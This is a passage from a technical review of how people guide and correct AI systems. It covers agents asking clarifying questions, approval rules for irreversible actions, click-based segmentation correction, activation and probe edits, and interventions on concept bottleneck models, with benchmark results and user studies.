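| JarvisBench (described below) | A language model with a user profile | Gives the simulated user's decision |

HiL-Bench's answerer resolves at most one blocker per question. If an agent asks "How quick is a quick pit stop, and which races should I count?", a colleague would probably answer both parts, but the answerer would resolve only one, so the agent would have to ask again. Agents that score well may therefore ask more separate questions than people would like.

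The answerer also makes mistakes. In a check against human labels, 97% of the questions it accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant ones, so an agent can ask a good question and still get no help. Trinh and colleagues added example questions to tasks where this happened often.

A larger difference is that every blocker has one exact resolution, and the answerer always knows it. A real user may not have decided how long a "quick pit stop" should be, may give the wrong figure, or may reply the next day. Even correct answers can be much less useful when they are indirect, as they were for some models in the failing-robot experiments.

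DelegationBench suggests that agents often fail to act when an answer does not fit their question. Pochampally replied with the same approval whatever the agents asked. Agents that had asked a simple permission question went on to act in 117 of 120 cases, but those that had asked about timing acted in only a third of cases, because "yes" does not give a time. A builder who adds an approval button should make sure that the agent asks questions the button can answer, or let the user type a reply.

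A builder can keep the scripted answerer for routine tests and check it against a sample of real exchanges. The sample should show how often people give a usable answer, how long they take and how often they say the question was unnecessary. Those figures can then replace the assumptions that the answerer knows everything and that questions don't burden the person answering.

### Deciding inside the model or outside it

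A separate rule can decide when to ask for help, instead of the model itself. You et al. tested one such rule on 2,000 trivia questions. Eight models could answer alone or consult a larger model that was right about 64% of the time. They stored every answer in advance, so the only difference was whether the model or the rule chose between them.

The rule compared the model's estimated chance of being right with the expert's accuracy minus the penalty for waiting. At 0.01 points per second, for example, a model with a 50% chance should wait up to 14 seconds for the expert. Across 18 combinations of penalty and wording, following the rule earned 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than the models' own choices. In some combinations, consulting the expert guaranteed a loss, yet some models still asked very often, so the gain would probably be smaller with moderate penalties.

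A simpler version did just as well. It used a single accuracy figure for each model, measured on other questions, and made the same choice for every question at a given cost. It earned 0.185 to 0.276 points more than the models' own choices. Confidence estimates for individual questions therefore added nothing here, and a builder could start with one measured accuracy.

Putting the calculation into the prompt worked less well. When You et al. gave three models a table of the expected scores alongside science questions, the accuracy of the models' own answers fell by 5.6 to 35.6 percentage points in one version of the test. Unrelated text of the same length had a much smaller effect. A rule outside the model avoids this problem because it doesn't change the prompt.

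A system can also decide whether to ask a human before an expensive model starts work. In *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025), handing 7.5% of queries to a human expert reduced a reasoning model's error rate on one set of problems from 3% to less than 1%, so the model must have been going to get more than a quarter of those queries wrong. The paper then adds a faster model that receives each query first and can send hard ones straight to the expert. With DeepSeek R1 as the reasoning model, this cut waiting time by about 40% and cost by about 50%.

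A written rule can be enough to get a model to ask for permission at the right time. Pochampally gave three models explicit policies about when to ask, and their accuracy, averaged over cases that did and did not call for a question, ranged from 97.3% to 100%. All six errors were unnecessary questions. So a builder who knows that permanent deletion needs approval should state that rule rather than expect the model to infer it.

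Software can enforce such a rule without relying on the model to remember it. In the downloads example, the agent's command specifies whether to move the file to the trash or delete it permanently, so a short program can hold a permanent deletion until the user approves it. The program also has to cover other ways the agent could permanently delete the file, such as through a general command line.

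Claude Code's default settings require approval for every action, but many experienced users turn this requirement off. Asking only about irreversible actions would burden users far less. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its API are irreversible. It used Claude to make this estimate from limited context, so the true share for a particular product could be quite different.

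A fixed rule cannot detect that the phrase "quick pit stops" is undefined. *JarvisBench* (Chen and Chen, 2026) uses a second language model for this, which watches the agent as it works. When the work reaches a decision that belongs to the user, the second model pauses the agent, asks the user one question and passes on the answer. The benchmark has 20 tasks for single agents and 10 projects for groups of agents, each scored out of 100.

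With GPT-5.6 Sol watching, the scores of six different working models rose by 4.9 to 24.7 points on the single-agent tasks. Five of them also completed the group projects, with gains of 12.5 to 28.2 points. The watching model asked at most one question per task on average. The choice of watching model made a large difference when Claude Opus 4.8 did the single-agent tasks:

| Watching model | Points gained | Questions per task | Points gained per question |
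|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.1 | 0.70 | 34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 13.3 | 0.60 | 22 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.3 | 0.85 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.4 | 0.50 | 23 |

GPT-OSS-120B asked more questions than GPT-5.6 Sol but gained about half as many points, so the number of questions is a poor measure of their timing or quality.

Without the watching model, the agent had no user to consult after the initial request, so the experiment compares some help with none. It does not show that a second model asks better than the agent itself would. Chen and Chen also chose tasks in which one answer from the user could plausibly improve the result. A fairer test would let the working agent ask the user questions itself, with the same limit on how many.

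A builder can combine these methods. The working agent or a second model can look for missing requirements, since a fixed rule cannot find them. A program can then use measured accuracy to decide whether each proposed question is worth asking, and can require approval for a short list of irreversible actions even when it judges the question not worth asking. The program can only filter the questions it receives, so the builder still has to test how many missing requirements the model overlooks, using some tasks with known missing requirements and some with none.

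## Letting people correct outputs with clicks, text and internal edits

A network can use a person's correction only if it has some way to take it in, and an ordinary image classifier accepts only an image. A builder can add an input for corrections and train the network to use it, or update the network's weights after each correction. The builder can also change the network's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an answer, for example by training a separate module that turns typed hints into such changes. If the network wasn't designed to take guidance, a small classifier can identify which activations to change.

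### Clicks as an extra input

The most developed example is interactive segmentation, in which a user helps a network outline an object in an image. The network marks every pixel as object or background, producing a *mask*. If a mask of a dog misses the tail and includes part of a cushion, the user can make a positive click on the tail or a negative click on the cushion, and the network then predicts the whole mask again.

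*Continuous Adaptation for Interactive Object Segmentation by Learning from Corrections* (Kontogianni, Gygli and colleagues, 2019) uses a network that receives the image's red, green and blue values along with two maps of the same size, one for positive clicks and one for negative clicks. Each click appears on its map as a small disk. *nnInteractive* (Isensee, Rokuss and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for three-dimensional medical scans that also receives its own previous mask. It accepts clicks, scribbles, boxes and loosely drawn outlines, and reduces the strength of earlier marks by 10% whenever the user adds a new one.

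Developers can't collect all the clicks for training in advance, because each click after the first depends on the mistakes in the network's latest mask. They therefore simulate the user. Kontogianni and colleagues train their network in two stages:

1. Place up to five random clicks on the object and up to five on the background, and train the network to predict the true mask from the image and the clicks.
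2. Compare the predicted mask with the true one, place a click at the centre of the largest error, and train the network on its new prediction. Repeat this, going back to the starting clicks from time to time so that the network also learns to work with only a few.

Isensee and colleagues made their simulated users more varied. Some switch between clicks, scribbles and boxes at random, some keep the same tool for several steps, and some never change tools. The training data also varies what counts as the object. A user who clicks on a liver may want the tumour inside it included or left out, so the network trains on both versions and learns to infer from further clicks which one the user wants.

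### Measuring the clicks

The usual measure of a mask's accuracy is *intersection over union* (IoU), the number of pixels shared by the predicted and true masks divided by the number in at least one of them. If the predicted mask has 100 pixels, the true one has 120 and they share 90, the IoU is 90/130, or 69%. Researchers report the average number of clicks needed to reach a target IoU, such as 90%.

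Tests usually stop at 20 clicks per object, and an object that hasn't reached the target accuracy by then counts as 20. If three objects need 2, 3 and 5 clicks and a fourth fails, the average is 7.5, even though none of the successful objects needed more than 5. A builder also needs to know how many objects failed.

On GrabCut, an old test set of 49 photographs, the best method that Kontogianni and colleagues list needed an average of 2.72 clicks to reach 90%. *U-CFR* (2026) needs 1.50 clicks to reach 90% and 1.82 to reach 95%. The average can't go below 1, so there is little room left for improvement on this test.

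Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, report results on 37 datasets for three generations of Meta's Segment Anything Model:

| Model | Average IoU after 1 click | After 3 clicks | After 5 clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 1 | 58.5% | 77.0% | 82.1% |
| SAM 2.1 | 66.4% | 80.3% | 84.3% |
| SAM 3 | 66.1% | 81.3% | 85.1% |

SAM 3 is only slightly better than SAM 2.1 at using clicks. Its main advance is that a user can type "striped cat" and get a mask for every striped cat in the image. If the model misses one, the user draws a box around it, and the model looks for similar objects it missed. After three such boxes, the main accuracy score was 21.6 points higher than with text alone, and 2.0 points higher than if a simulated user had perfectly corrected individual objects instead. The gains levelled off after four boxes, because another example doesn't fix a badly drawn outline.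 Correcting individual masks from then on raised the score further.

Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026) is a drop-in replacement for SAM 3 that tracks up to 16 objects in a video at once and roughly doubles the speed for videos with a medium number of objects. Meta says SAM 3 has difficulty with specialist terms such as "platelet" in medical and scientific images, but adapts quickly when fine-tuned on a small amount of labelled data.

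A correction can make the mask worse. In *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026), the first correction after a starting box lowered IoU from 71.5% to 68.6% for MedSAM2 and from 73.1% to 66.6% for SAM 2. Both had recovered by the third correction, and *SonoBase*, the paper's own model, reached 80% after three. The paper estimates that a starting box and three corrections would take a user 10 seconds, but a user who corrects one small error and sees the mask get worse may well give up sooner, so a tool should at least have an undo button.

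### Tests with real people

Most of these figures come from simulated users who always click near the middle of the largest error. *NegROI* (2026) describes this as an approximation of an ideal user who always picks the most informative mistake. In *RClicks*, Antonov, Moskalenko and colleagues (2024) tested how much real people differ from these simulated users. They showed online workers a photograph, then the object to select, then the photograph again, and asked for one click. For later rounds, they used errors made by existing models. They collected 475,544 valid clicks.

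Even this many clicks can't directly test a new model over several rounds, because the new model makes different mistakes. Antonov and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict where people click and used it as a more realistic simulated user. With this simulated user, models needed 5% to 29% more clicks to reach 90% IoU than with the standard simulation. Models also needed 3% to 79% more rounds with the least typical clicks than with the most typical ones, depending on the model and dataset. No model was both the fastest and the least sensitive to click position on every dataset.

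Newer papers still use versions of the standard simulation. *UniPro* (2026) simulates clicks at the centre of the largest error, and *MEOW* (2026) tries 32 random points in the wrongly marked area and picks the one farthest from the area's edge. Builders who use these papers' click counts should allow for real users needing more.

Isensee and colleagues also tested *nnInteractive* with doctors, who outlined 12 tumours on scans used to plan radiotherapy. Outlining took an average of 179 seconds with the tool and 635 seconds by hand. The study compared the outlines by Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The median score was 0.84 between a resident and a specialist working by hand, 0.85 between the resident and the tool, and 0.79 between the specialist and the tool. These differences were not statistically significant. The time saved is large enough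 to be convincing, but 12 tumours are too few to rule out a real loss of accuracy.

The tool responds in 0.12 to 0.20 seconds for small structures and about 1.2 seconds for a liver. In simulations, loosely drawn outlines worked best and single clicks worst, so a builder who adds only clicks may omit the most useful kind of correction.

### Updating the weights

A segmentation network that receives clicks as input can still produce a mask that contradicts them. For example, a user may click on a dog's tail that the first mask missed, and the new mask may still leave it out. Kontogianni and colleagues avoid this by treating each click as a training example, since the user has supplied the right label for that pixel. After each click, the program adjusts the network's weights until its mask agrees with the clicks.

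A few labelled pixels are very little to train on. The network could get them right while forgetting what it knows about the shapes of objects. This is the risk of *drift*, in which the weights move away from what the original training taught. The training loss therefore has three parts:

loss = λ × (error on clicked pixels) + (1 − λ) × (difference from the mask before the update) + γ × Σ importance × (change in weight)²

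The middle part discourages changes where the user has not clicked. The last part penalizes changes to each weight according to how strongly that weight affects the network's predictions.

The program can discard the new weights once the user has finished an object, or make one small update after each object and keep it for the next image. For discarded updates, Kontogianni and colleagues set λ to 1, which removes the middle part. For kept updates, where drift could build up, they set λ to 0.5 and doubled γ to protect more strongly against it.

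Combining both kinds of update reduced the average number of simulated clicks as follows:

| Images | Target IoU | Fixed weights | Updated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (Berkeley) | 90% | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| 6,000 objects of types not seen in training | 85% | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Doughnuts only | 85% | 11.6 | 6.5 |
| Rooftops from the air | 80% | 8.9 | 3.6 |
| Retinas | 90% | 13.3 | 3.1 |

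The gains are largest on images that differ most from the everyday photographs used in training. Most of the gain on retinal images came from keeping the updates. These images still took an average of 11.4 clicks when the updates were discarded after each image, but 3.6 when the updates were kept and nothing else changed.

The extra computing time is small compared with the time it saves. Kontogianni and colleagues recommend three update steps per click, which take about 0.5 seconds, and cite a study in which users took about 3 seconds per click. At those speeds, segmenting a doughnut would take about 35 seconds with fixed weights and 23 seconds with updated ones.

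Keeping the updates turns guidance into training data, so mistakes last longer. If a user wrongly marks a shadow as part of a roof, keeping the update makes the network slightly more likely to include shadows on later roofs, whereas discarding it limits the error to one mask. Weights adapted to hundreds of retinal images may also do worse on the next user's holiday photograph. A builder who keeps updates should give each user or project a separate copy of the weights, test each copy regularly on a fixed set of older images, and be able to restore the original weights.

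Sometimes a correction is meant to make a lasting change to the model. *But that's not why* (Gerstenberger, Wiegand and colleagues, 2022) studies a bird classifier that compares each photograph with 2,000 stored image patches. About 200 showed only background, such as leaves or water. Users can reject such patches, and retraining then moves the stored patches towards parts of birds. After about 350 simulated clicks over five rounds, no background-only patches remained. Accuracy on the same set of birds fell from 77.8% to 74.9%, probably because the background in those photographs often helps to identify the species. The change could still be worthwhile if the classifier will be used where birds appear against other backgrounds.

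### Turning a typed hint into a change in activations

Rupprecht and colleagues left the weights of a segmentation network alone and trained a second, smaller network to steer it. Inside an image network, a layer's activations form a stack of grids called *feature maps*. Each map tends to respond to a particular kind of pattern, and each position in it corresponds to a region of the image. The smaller network reads a hint such as "find the person on the top left" and calculates how much to strengthen, weaken or shift each map:

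A′(h, w, c) = (1 + α(h) + β(w) + s(c)) × A(h, w, c) + b(c)

*A* is the activation in row *h*, column *w* and map *c*. The values *α* and *β* strengthen or weaken whole rows and columns, *s* does the same for a whole map, and *b* raises or lowers every activation in a map. If all four are zero, the hint changes nothing. Setting *s* to −1 and *α* and *β* to zero switches off the original map.

For example, suppose a map that responds to people has an activation of 2.0 everywhere. Given a hint about a person on the left, the smaller network might set *s* to 0.5 for that map and *β* to 0.5 for the left-hand columns. The activation becomes 4.0 on the left and 3.0 elsewhere. For 1,024 maps of 32 by 32, the smaller network predicts 1,088 scaling values and 1,024 shifts, instead of a separate change for each of about a million activations.

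A program wrote the training hints automatically. It compared the network's output with the true labels, picked a class that the network had missed or wrongly included, and filled in a "find" or "remove" template. The smaller network then learned to make changes that fixed the named class without spoiling pixels that were already right.

Rupprecht and colleagues tested this on photographs with 182 classes of objects and materials. The main network scored an average IoU of 30.5% on its own and 36.5% after one "find" hint. "Remove" hints helped less, raising the score to 32.6% in a similar test, because they identify a wrong label but not its replacement. The program also generated the test hints from the true labels, so they were always correct and used familiar wording.

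With a mixture of "find" and "remove" hints, the score rose from 34.0% after one hint to 35.0% after two, then fell to 34.2% after three and 31.4% after four. The researchers had trained the system on single hints, and repeated hints strengthened some maps too much. A builder who expects users to give several hints should include such sequences in training, as the click-based systems do.

Rupprecht and colleagues also tried a version that needs no extra training. The program prompts the user for the correct class of one uncertain pixel, then searches for values of *α*, *β*, *s* and *b* that make the network predict that class for the pixel. On an easier set of photographs, 10 answers per image raised an older network's IoU from 62.6% to 76.9%, and 20 answers raised it to 81.0%. At the time, the best network on that benchmark scored 86.9% with no help, so switching to that network would have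 worked better than collecting 20 answers per image.

### Writing a fact into a network that never learned to listen

A driving agent may take in only what its sensors detect, with no input for a passenger who says that another car is coming. Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues (2022), in *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior*, show how to give such an agent the missing fact. The method relies on the agent already having some internal representation of whether another car is near:

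1. Run the trained agent on many situations, and record its activations along with whether another car was near.
2. Train a probe, like the one described earlier for medical questions, to read this fact from the activations.
3. When a person reports a car that the agent has missed, change the activations in small steps until the probe's output is "car".
4. Feed the changed activations into the rest of the agent, which then chooses an action.

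Each step moves the activations *z* in the direction that most quickly reduces the probe's error:

z ← z − δ × ∇L(p(z), fact)

where *p*(*z*) is the probe's output, *L* is its error compared with the fact, and *δ* is the size of the step.

The edit can change the probe's output without changing what the agent does. If the agent stores the fact in two places, the probe may read one while the agent's later layers use the other. Tucker and colleagues reduce this problem by hiding a random part of the activations while training the probe, which forces the probe to use every place where the fact appears. Concept bottleneck models avoid the problem because their final answer depends only on the named properties.

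In a simulated road junction, the researchers hid nearby cars from one of two agents, and 86% of trials finished without a collision. Writing the cars' true positions into that agent's activations at every moment raised this to more than 99%. In another game, one agent had to tell a second where to find it, using signals the two had developed in training. When the researchers gave the first agent a false reading of its own position, the second never found it. Correcting the position through a probe raised the success rate to nearly 80%, without anyone having to work out what the signals meant.

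The gain was much smaller for a ten-class image classifier, whose accuracy rose from about 51% to between 53% and 54% when it was told whether each picture showed an animal or a vehicle. A builder could use the same fact more simply by ruling out the classes that don't fit. If the fact is true, this can never make a right answer wrong. Probes are more useful when the fact doesn't directly determine the output, as when an agent could avoid a car in several ways. All these networks were small, and the facts came from the simulator or the true labels.

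### Choosing between them

| Method | What needs training | Work for each correction | How long the correction lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks as input | The main network, with simulated clicks | One new prediction | Until the user finishes the object, though the network may ignore it |
| Weight updates | Nothing more, if the network already accepts clicks | About 0.5 seconds with three steps | One object, or all later ones if the builder keeps the weights |
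| Typed hints | A smaller network, with automatically written hints | One reading of the hint and a new prediction | One image |
| Probe edits | A probe for each kind of fact | 50 to 600 small steps in the experiments | One decision, unless the agent has a memory |

For most image tools, the best starting point is to give the model clicks as input, because this is fast and supported by far more evidence than the other methods, including tests with real users. Weight updates are worth adding when someone has to process hundreds of similar images that differ from the training data. Typed hints suit corrections that are easier to say than to point at, but a builder starting now could first try a model that already accepts text, such as SAM 3.

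Probe edits are mainly for agents that the builder can't retrain. The builder should test an edit by checking whether the agent's actions change, since the probe's output will change even if the actions don't. An agent without a memory needs the edit repeated at every step, so if a passenger reports a car once, the software has to keep track of that report and determine when it is out of date.

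## Letting people correct the concepts a network has recognised

A builder who can train the network can use a concept bottleneck model instead of probe edits. This model bases its label only on a list of named properties, or *concepts*. Researchers call a person's correction to the list an *intervention*.

### One intervention, step by step

Early programs for recognising faces and animals also worked through named properties, but networks that went straight from image to label overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the idea for deep networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Their design has two parts:

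1. A *concept predictor* takes the image and gives each concept a value between 0 and 1.
2. A *label predictor* takes only those values and gives each label a score.

Suppose a model uses three concepts to tell a shrike from a mockingbird, and its label predictor multiplies each concept value by a weight:

| Concept | Predicted value | Weight for shrike | Weight for mockingbird |
|---|---|---|---|
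| Hooked beak | 0.2 | 3 | −1 |
| Black eye mask | 0.3 | 2 | −1 |
| Long tail | 0.9 | 0 | 3 |

Shrike: 3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.9 = 1.2

Mockingbird: −1 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.9 = 2.2

To turn scores into probabilities, the model raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. This gives the mockingbird 73% and the shrike 27%.

A user who can see the hook changes the first value from 0.2 to 1, and the program reruns the label predictor. The shrike's score rises to 3.6 and the mockingbird's falls to 1.4, so the shrike's probability is now 90%. The model treats the new value as certain, so a user who mistook a straight beak for a hooked one would change the prediction just as much. The bird app described at the start instead weighted each answer by how often people give it.

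Koh and colleagues built such models by resizing one layer of an existing image network to have one unit per concept. They used 112 yes-or-no attributes for 200 bird species, and 10 clinical measures, such as bone spurs, for grading arthritis in knee X-rays. They compared three ways to train the two parts:

- *Independent*: train the label predictor on the true concept values.
- *Sequential*: train the concept predictor first, then train the label predictor on its outputs.
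- *Joint*: train both at once, with a loss equal to the label error plus λ times the concept error.

On birds, the joint model misidentified 19.9%, compared with 24.0% for the independent model, 24.3% for the sequential one and 17.5% for an ordinary network. On X-rays, all three did about as well as an ordinary network or slightly better. Correcting two concepts cut the typical error in the arthritis grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

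The independent model benefited most from corrections, because its label predictor had trained on true concept values. On X-rays, it was the most accurate model once all ten concepts were correct, but slightly less accurate than the others with no corrections. Independent training is therefore worth considering when users are expected to correct many concepts, even if accuracy without corrections is slightly lower.

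### Results with perfect corrections

A program made those corrections, using the true values in the dataset. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, report a newer simulation of this kind. Their model compares the concepts it finds in a photograph with the concepts it associates with each class name. For each test image, the program increased the value of every concept labelled as present:

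| | ImageNet (everyday objects and animals) | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 81.7% | 76.5% |
| Accuracy after | 87.1% | 83.2% |
| Share of wrong predictions that became right | 41.1% | 60.7% |
| Share of right predictions that became wrong | 2.7% | 9.9% |
| Accuracy after a scrambled intervention | 81.1% | 53.5% |

The net gain on birds was 388 photographs, which works out at about 830 predictions fixed and 440 correct ones made wrong. Larger increases made more correct predictions wrong. A person who intervened only when a prediction looked wrong would probably cause fewer of these errors.

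The scrambled intervention is a control. It increased as many concepts in each image as the real intervention did, and each concept as often overall, but the concepts no longer matched what the image showed. Accuracy fell slightly on ImageNet and by 23 points on birds, so the gains did not come simply from increasing some values.

The scrambling control does not rule out the possibility that the concept labels themselves reveal information about the image's class. To label the training images, Shi and colleagues had an object detector look only for concepts on the list for the image's true class. If they labelled the test images the same way, marking a concept as present also reveals something about the class. Scrambling removes both this information and the concept's meaning, so the control cannot separate their effects.

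Koh and colleagues' bird tests have a related problem. The annotations of individual photographs were noisy, so the researchers gave every bird of a species the most common value of each concept for that species. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) used the original annotations instead. Label predictors of three types (linear, neural and tree-based) all had low accuracy when given these annotations directly, without a concept predictor. This suggests that someone describing what they see in one photograph would help the model less than the species-level values do.

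Interventions can also save work, because a person can check a few concepts instead of a whole case. *Measuring What Matters* tests this with a model that judges whether completed Sudoku boards are valid. Each of its 27 concepts is whether a particular row, column or block follows the rules. The model answers only when it is confident enough to meet a 99% accuracy target. With digits that were hard to read, it answered 58.8% of boards without help, compared with 4.3% for an ordinary network. Letting a perfect checker verify up to three concepts on each remaining board raised the share answered to 70.6%. Verifying every concept raised it to 88.5%, but after subtracting the share of concepts checked, both versions saved 66.6% of the work.

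### When concept values carry extra information

An accurate correction can make a prediction worse if the model was using the concept's value to carry other information. Suppose a jointly trained model gives "hooked beak" a value of 0.2 for mockingbirds and 0.3 for catbirds. Both values mean "probably not hooked" to a user, but the label predictor can use the difference to tell the species apart. If the user sets the value to 0 to confirm that the beak is not hooked, the difference disappears and the prediction may get worse.

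Researchers call this *leakage*. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage about the label as

I(predicted concept value; label) > I(true concept value; label).

Here *I* is *mutual information*, also called expected information gain. It measures how much a concept's value reveals, on average, about the label. A concept's value can also leak information about other concepts.

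Correcting a model's concepts can make its predictions worse. When Koh and colleagues gave the concepts very little weight in joint training (λ = 0.01), replacing the model's concept values with the true ones slightly increased its error on X-rays.

Automatic labelling can cause much larger losses. *Measuring What Matters* uses pictures of fictional robots whose body parts determine which of two types they belong to. An ordinary network got 88% right. The standard concept bottleneck model's accuracy depended on the source of its concepts:

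| Source of the concepts and their labels | No corrections | All uncertain concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The rule that determines the type | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| A list that people might make from a sample of robots | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same list, with labels from an image-text model | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| A list written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |

To find out why corrections did harm, the researchers rounded each of the model's concept values to 0 or 1. A value of 0.8 became 1, for example, which left the model's yes-or-no answer unchanged. With the automatically produced concepts, accuracy still fell by about as much as it did with true corrections. The model must have been using the exact values, and any intervention removed that information. The same drop appeared on two real datasets.

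### When the model gets around its concepts

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in several recent designs that use only linear layers. If *z* is the network's description of an image, the concept values are *Cz* and the label scores are *L*(*Cz*), where *C* and *L* are tables of weights. But *L*(*Cz*) equals (*LC*)*z*, so a single linear layer could compute the same scores directly from *z*. When the researchers replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, accuracy stayed above 85% on a set of 100 ImageNet classes. Changing one of these "concepts" would still change the scores, but the user could not predict the effect from its name.

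Their solution is to add a non-linear step before the concept values, so that accuracy depends on which concepts the builder chooses. This does not prevent leakage. Koh and colleagues' concept predictors were already non-linear, and their model with a low λ still performed worse when given the true concept values.

Other models include a direct path from the image to the label to recover accuracy. A correction then changes only the path that runs through the concepts. If a radiologist tells such a model that an apparent bone spur is only a flaw in the X-ray, the direct path may still treat it as a spur.

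In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2025) masked parts of a bird in a photograph. The model became more confident about several concepts that referred to the hidden parts, and two of the four concepts shown were wrong, but it still named the right species. This is only one photograph, but it shows why a correct species label is poor evidence that the model recognised the concepts properly.

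### When other concepts stay wrong

Correcting one concept can leave the model with an impossible description. If a user sets "red wing" to 1 while "black wing" stays at 0.9, the label predictor gets a combination that may never have appeared in training. Koh and colleagues therefore corrected all the wing colours together, as if the person had answered "What colour is the wing?" Park's model instead updates related concepts automatically.

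Users can't correct a concept that is missing from the list. In the robot experiment, the list of concepts that people might choose included individual foot shapes, but 40% of test robots had foot shapes that did not appear in training. Even with every listed concept correct, the model got only 77% of these robots right, compared with 92% of the others. With the general concepts from the true rule, it got 91% of the robots with new foot shapes right and 93% of the others. For properties that vary a lot, builders should include general concepts such as "pointed foot" as well as specific ones.

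### Remedies and tests

In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) try to reduce leakage by penalizing the amount of information that concept values carry about the image. Other parts of the loss still reward accurate concepts and labels. Accuracy on bird images rose from 70.8% to 72.7% for a jointly trained model with soft concept values, and from 79.7% to 86.0% on another image set. They also report less leakage and more reliable interventions. Accuracy gains were less consistent on animal photographs, where one type of model fell from 83.6% to 82.3%.

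Huang and colleagues instead train the network so that the internal units supporting one concept respond together, and separately from those supporting others. Accuracy on birds rose from 65.3% to 68.7% with almost no change in concept accuracy, and the model responded more to corrections. The accuracy comparison comes from a single training run, so the gain may be partly due to chance.

In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, the label predictor receives only text, so no information can be hidden in the decimals of a concept value. Software also removes the names of classes and groups from the text. A caption could still mention something irrelevant, such as the background, but the user would be able to see this by reading the caption.

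Espinosa Zarlenga argues against removing all leakage, because most concept lists are incomplete. If a list for classifying animals leaves out scales, a model needs some other information to recognise reptiles. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes allowing useful leakage, but also training the model to predict the label well when every concept has its true value, so that corrections help.

The robot experiment suggests that extra information is not enough by itself. Three designs that passed on more information from the image did not beat the ordinary network when the concept list omitted the general foot shape, even after all corrections. In one of them, a probe could recover the missing foot shape with 99% accuracy, but the label predictor made little use of it.

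A builder therefore needs to test interventions directly. *Measuring What Matters* gives an example in which ordinary accuracy favours the wrong model. The researchers stopped the label predictor from using the robots' knees, which the concept predictor could not recognise. This made the model more accurate before corrections, but correcting every concept then added only 1 to 2 points instead of about 8, and the original model ended up ahead. A useful set of tests is:

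1. Replace the concept values with the model's own rounded answers. A large drop in accuracy is a sign of leakage.
2. Supply true values for one group of concepts at a time, and count the predictions that get worse as well as those that improve.
3. Supply scrambled values. If these help as much as true ones, the names of the concepts mean little to the model.
4. Supply answers from the people who will use the system.

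The last test has to measure accuracy for each concept, because average accuracy can mislead. In the robot experiment, a simulated expert and a language model each got about 80% of concepts right, but the expert's corrections produced 42% of the gain from perfect corrections and the language model's produced 11%. The language model did no better than chance on the knee concepts, which needed correcting most often.

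### Clinicians and blackjack players

Koh and colleagues said in 2020 that careful studies with people would be needed to show that human corrections help. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two such studies. In one, 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed 10 photographs as melanoma or a harmless growth. They saw the model's diagnosis and 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", each with a slider they could move. Half the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the image that influenced the model.

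In the other study, 104 people played 15 games of blackjack, and a model suggested moves in every game but the first. Its concepts described the player's total and the dealer's cards. One version of the model was 98.9% accurate, and the other was 81.3% accurate because it had trained on cards with a different design for aces and sevens. Players saw the suggestion alone, the suggestion with concepts, or the suggestion with concepts and sliders. Some of the players with sliders also saw a heat map.

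| | Clinicians | Blackjack players |
|---|---|---|
| People who could intervene | 12 | 52 |
| People who did | 7 | 23 |
| Interventions | 93 | 243 |
| Interventions that changed the model's answer | 14 | 29 |

The clinicians' interventions mostly maintained or improved the concepts' accuracy, but did not generally improve the model's diagnoses. Diagnostic accuracy stayed about the same after one to three interventions on an image and fell after more than three. In blackjack, interventions lowered the accuracy of the better model and maintained or raised that of the worse one.

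These results may understate how well corrections work, because many of the interventions were experiments. Furby and colleagues classed an intervention as exploratory if the person set a slider to an intermediate value or changed the same concept more than once. By that definition, 45 of the clinicians' 93 interventions and 73 of the 84 on the better blackjack model were exploratory. A player might, for example, enter a false value on purpose to see what the model would suggest if the dealer had a ten. If the suggestion gets worse, that does not show that true corrections fail.

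Intervening did not clearly improve people's final decisions either. Clinicians who intervened got 78.6% of diagnoses right, and those who did not got 78.0%. Both figures are above the model's 70% on these images, but no clinicians worked without the model, so it is unclear whether the model helped them. Among blackjack players who had sliders but no heat map, those who intervened on the worse model chose the best move 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for those who left the sliders alone. With the better model, those who intervened chose the best move 83.8% of the time, compared with 86.6% for those who did not. The groups were small, and people chose whether to intervene. Across the whole blackjack study, the difference was not statistically significant.

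Furby and colleagues measured trust by how often clinicians agreed with the model. When clinicians did not intervene, they agreed with it 81.8% of the time, more often than the model was right. When they did intervene, they agreed with its first diagnosis 65.6% of the time. The researchers conclude that interventions helped clinicians trust the model about as much as its accuracy justified. But clinicians may have intervened when they already doubted the diagnosis.

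The paper also reports that interventions increased trust. For clinicians, this result depends on counting agreement with any diagnosis the model gave, which gives people who intervene more chances to agree. They agreed with the model's last diagnosis as often as with its first. In blackjack, agreement rose from 76.7% with the first suggestion to 83.3% with the last, or from 46 to 50 of about 60 moves. Since the better model's suggestions got worse after interventions, some of this extra agreement may have been misplaced.

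### A larger trial with emails and sparrows

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) criticise these studies for their small groups, their use of sliders, and their lack of groups working without a model. They ran two larger experiments, with 705 participants in total. One asked people to spot fraudulent emails, using concepts such as "time pressure". The other asked them to tell two species of sparrow apart, using visible features such as a striped chest.

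Each person classified 10 items. The model had only six concepts, which people could switch on or off, and it was right on eight of the items. The researchers assigned people at random to one of four levels of help:

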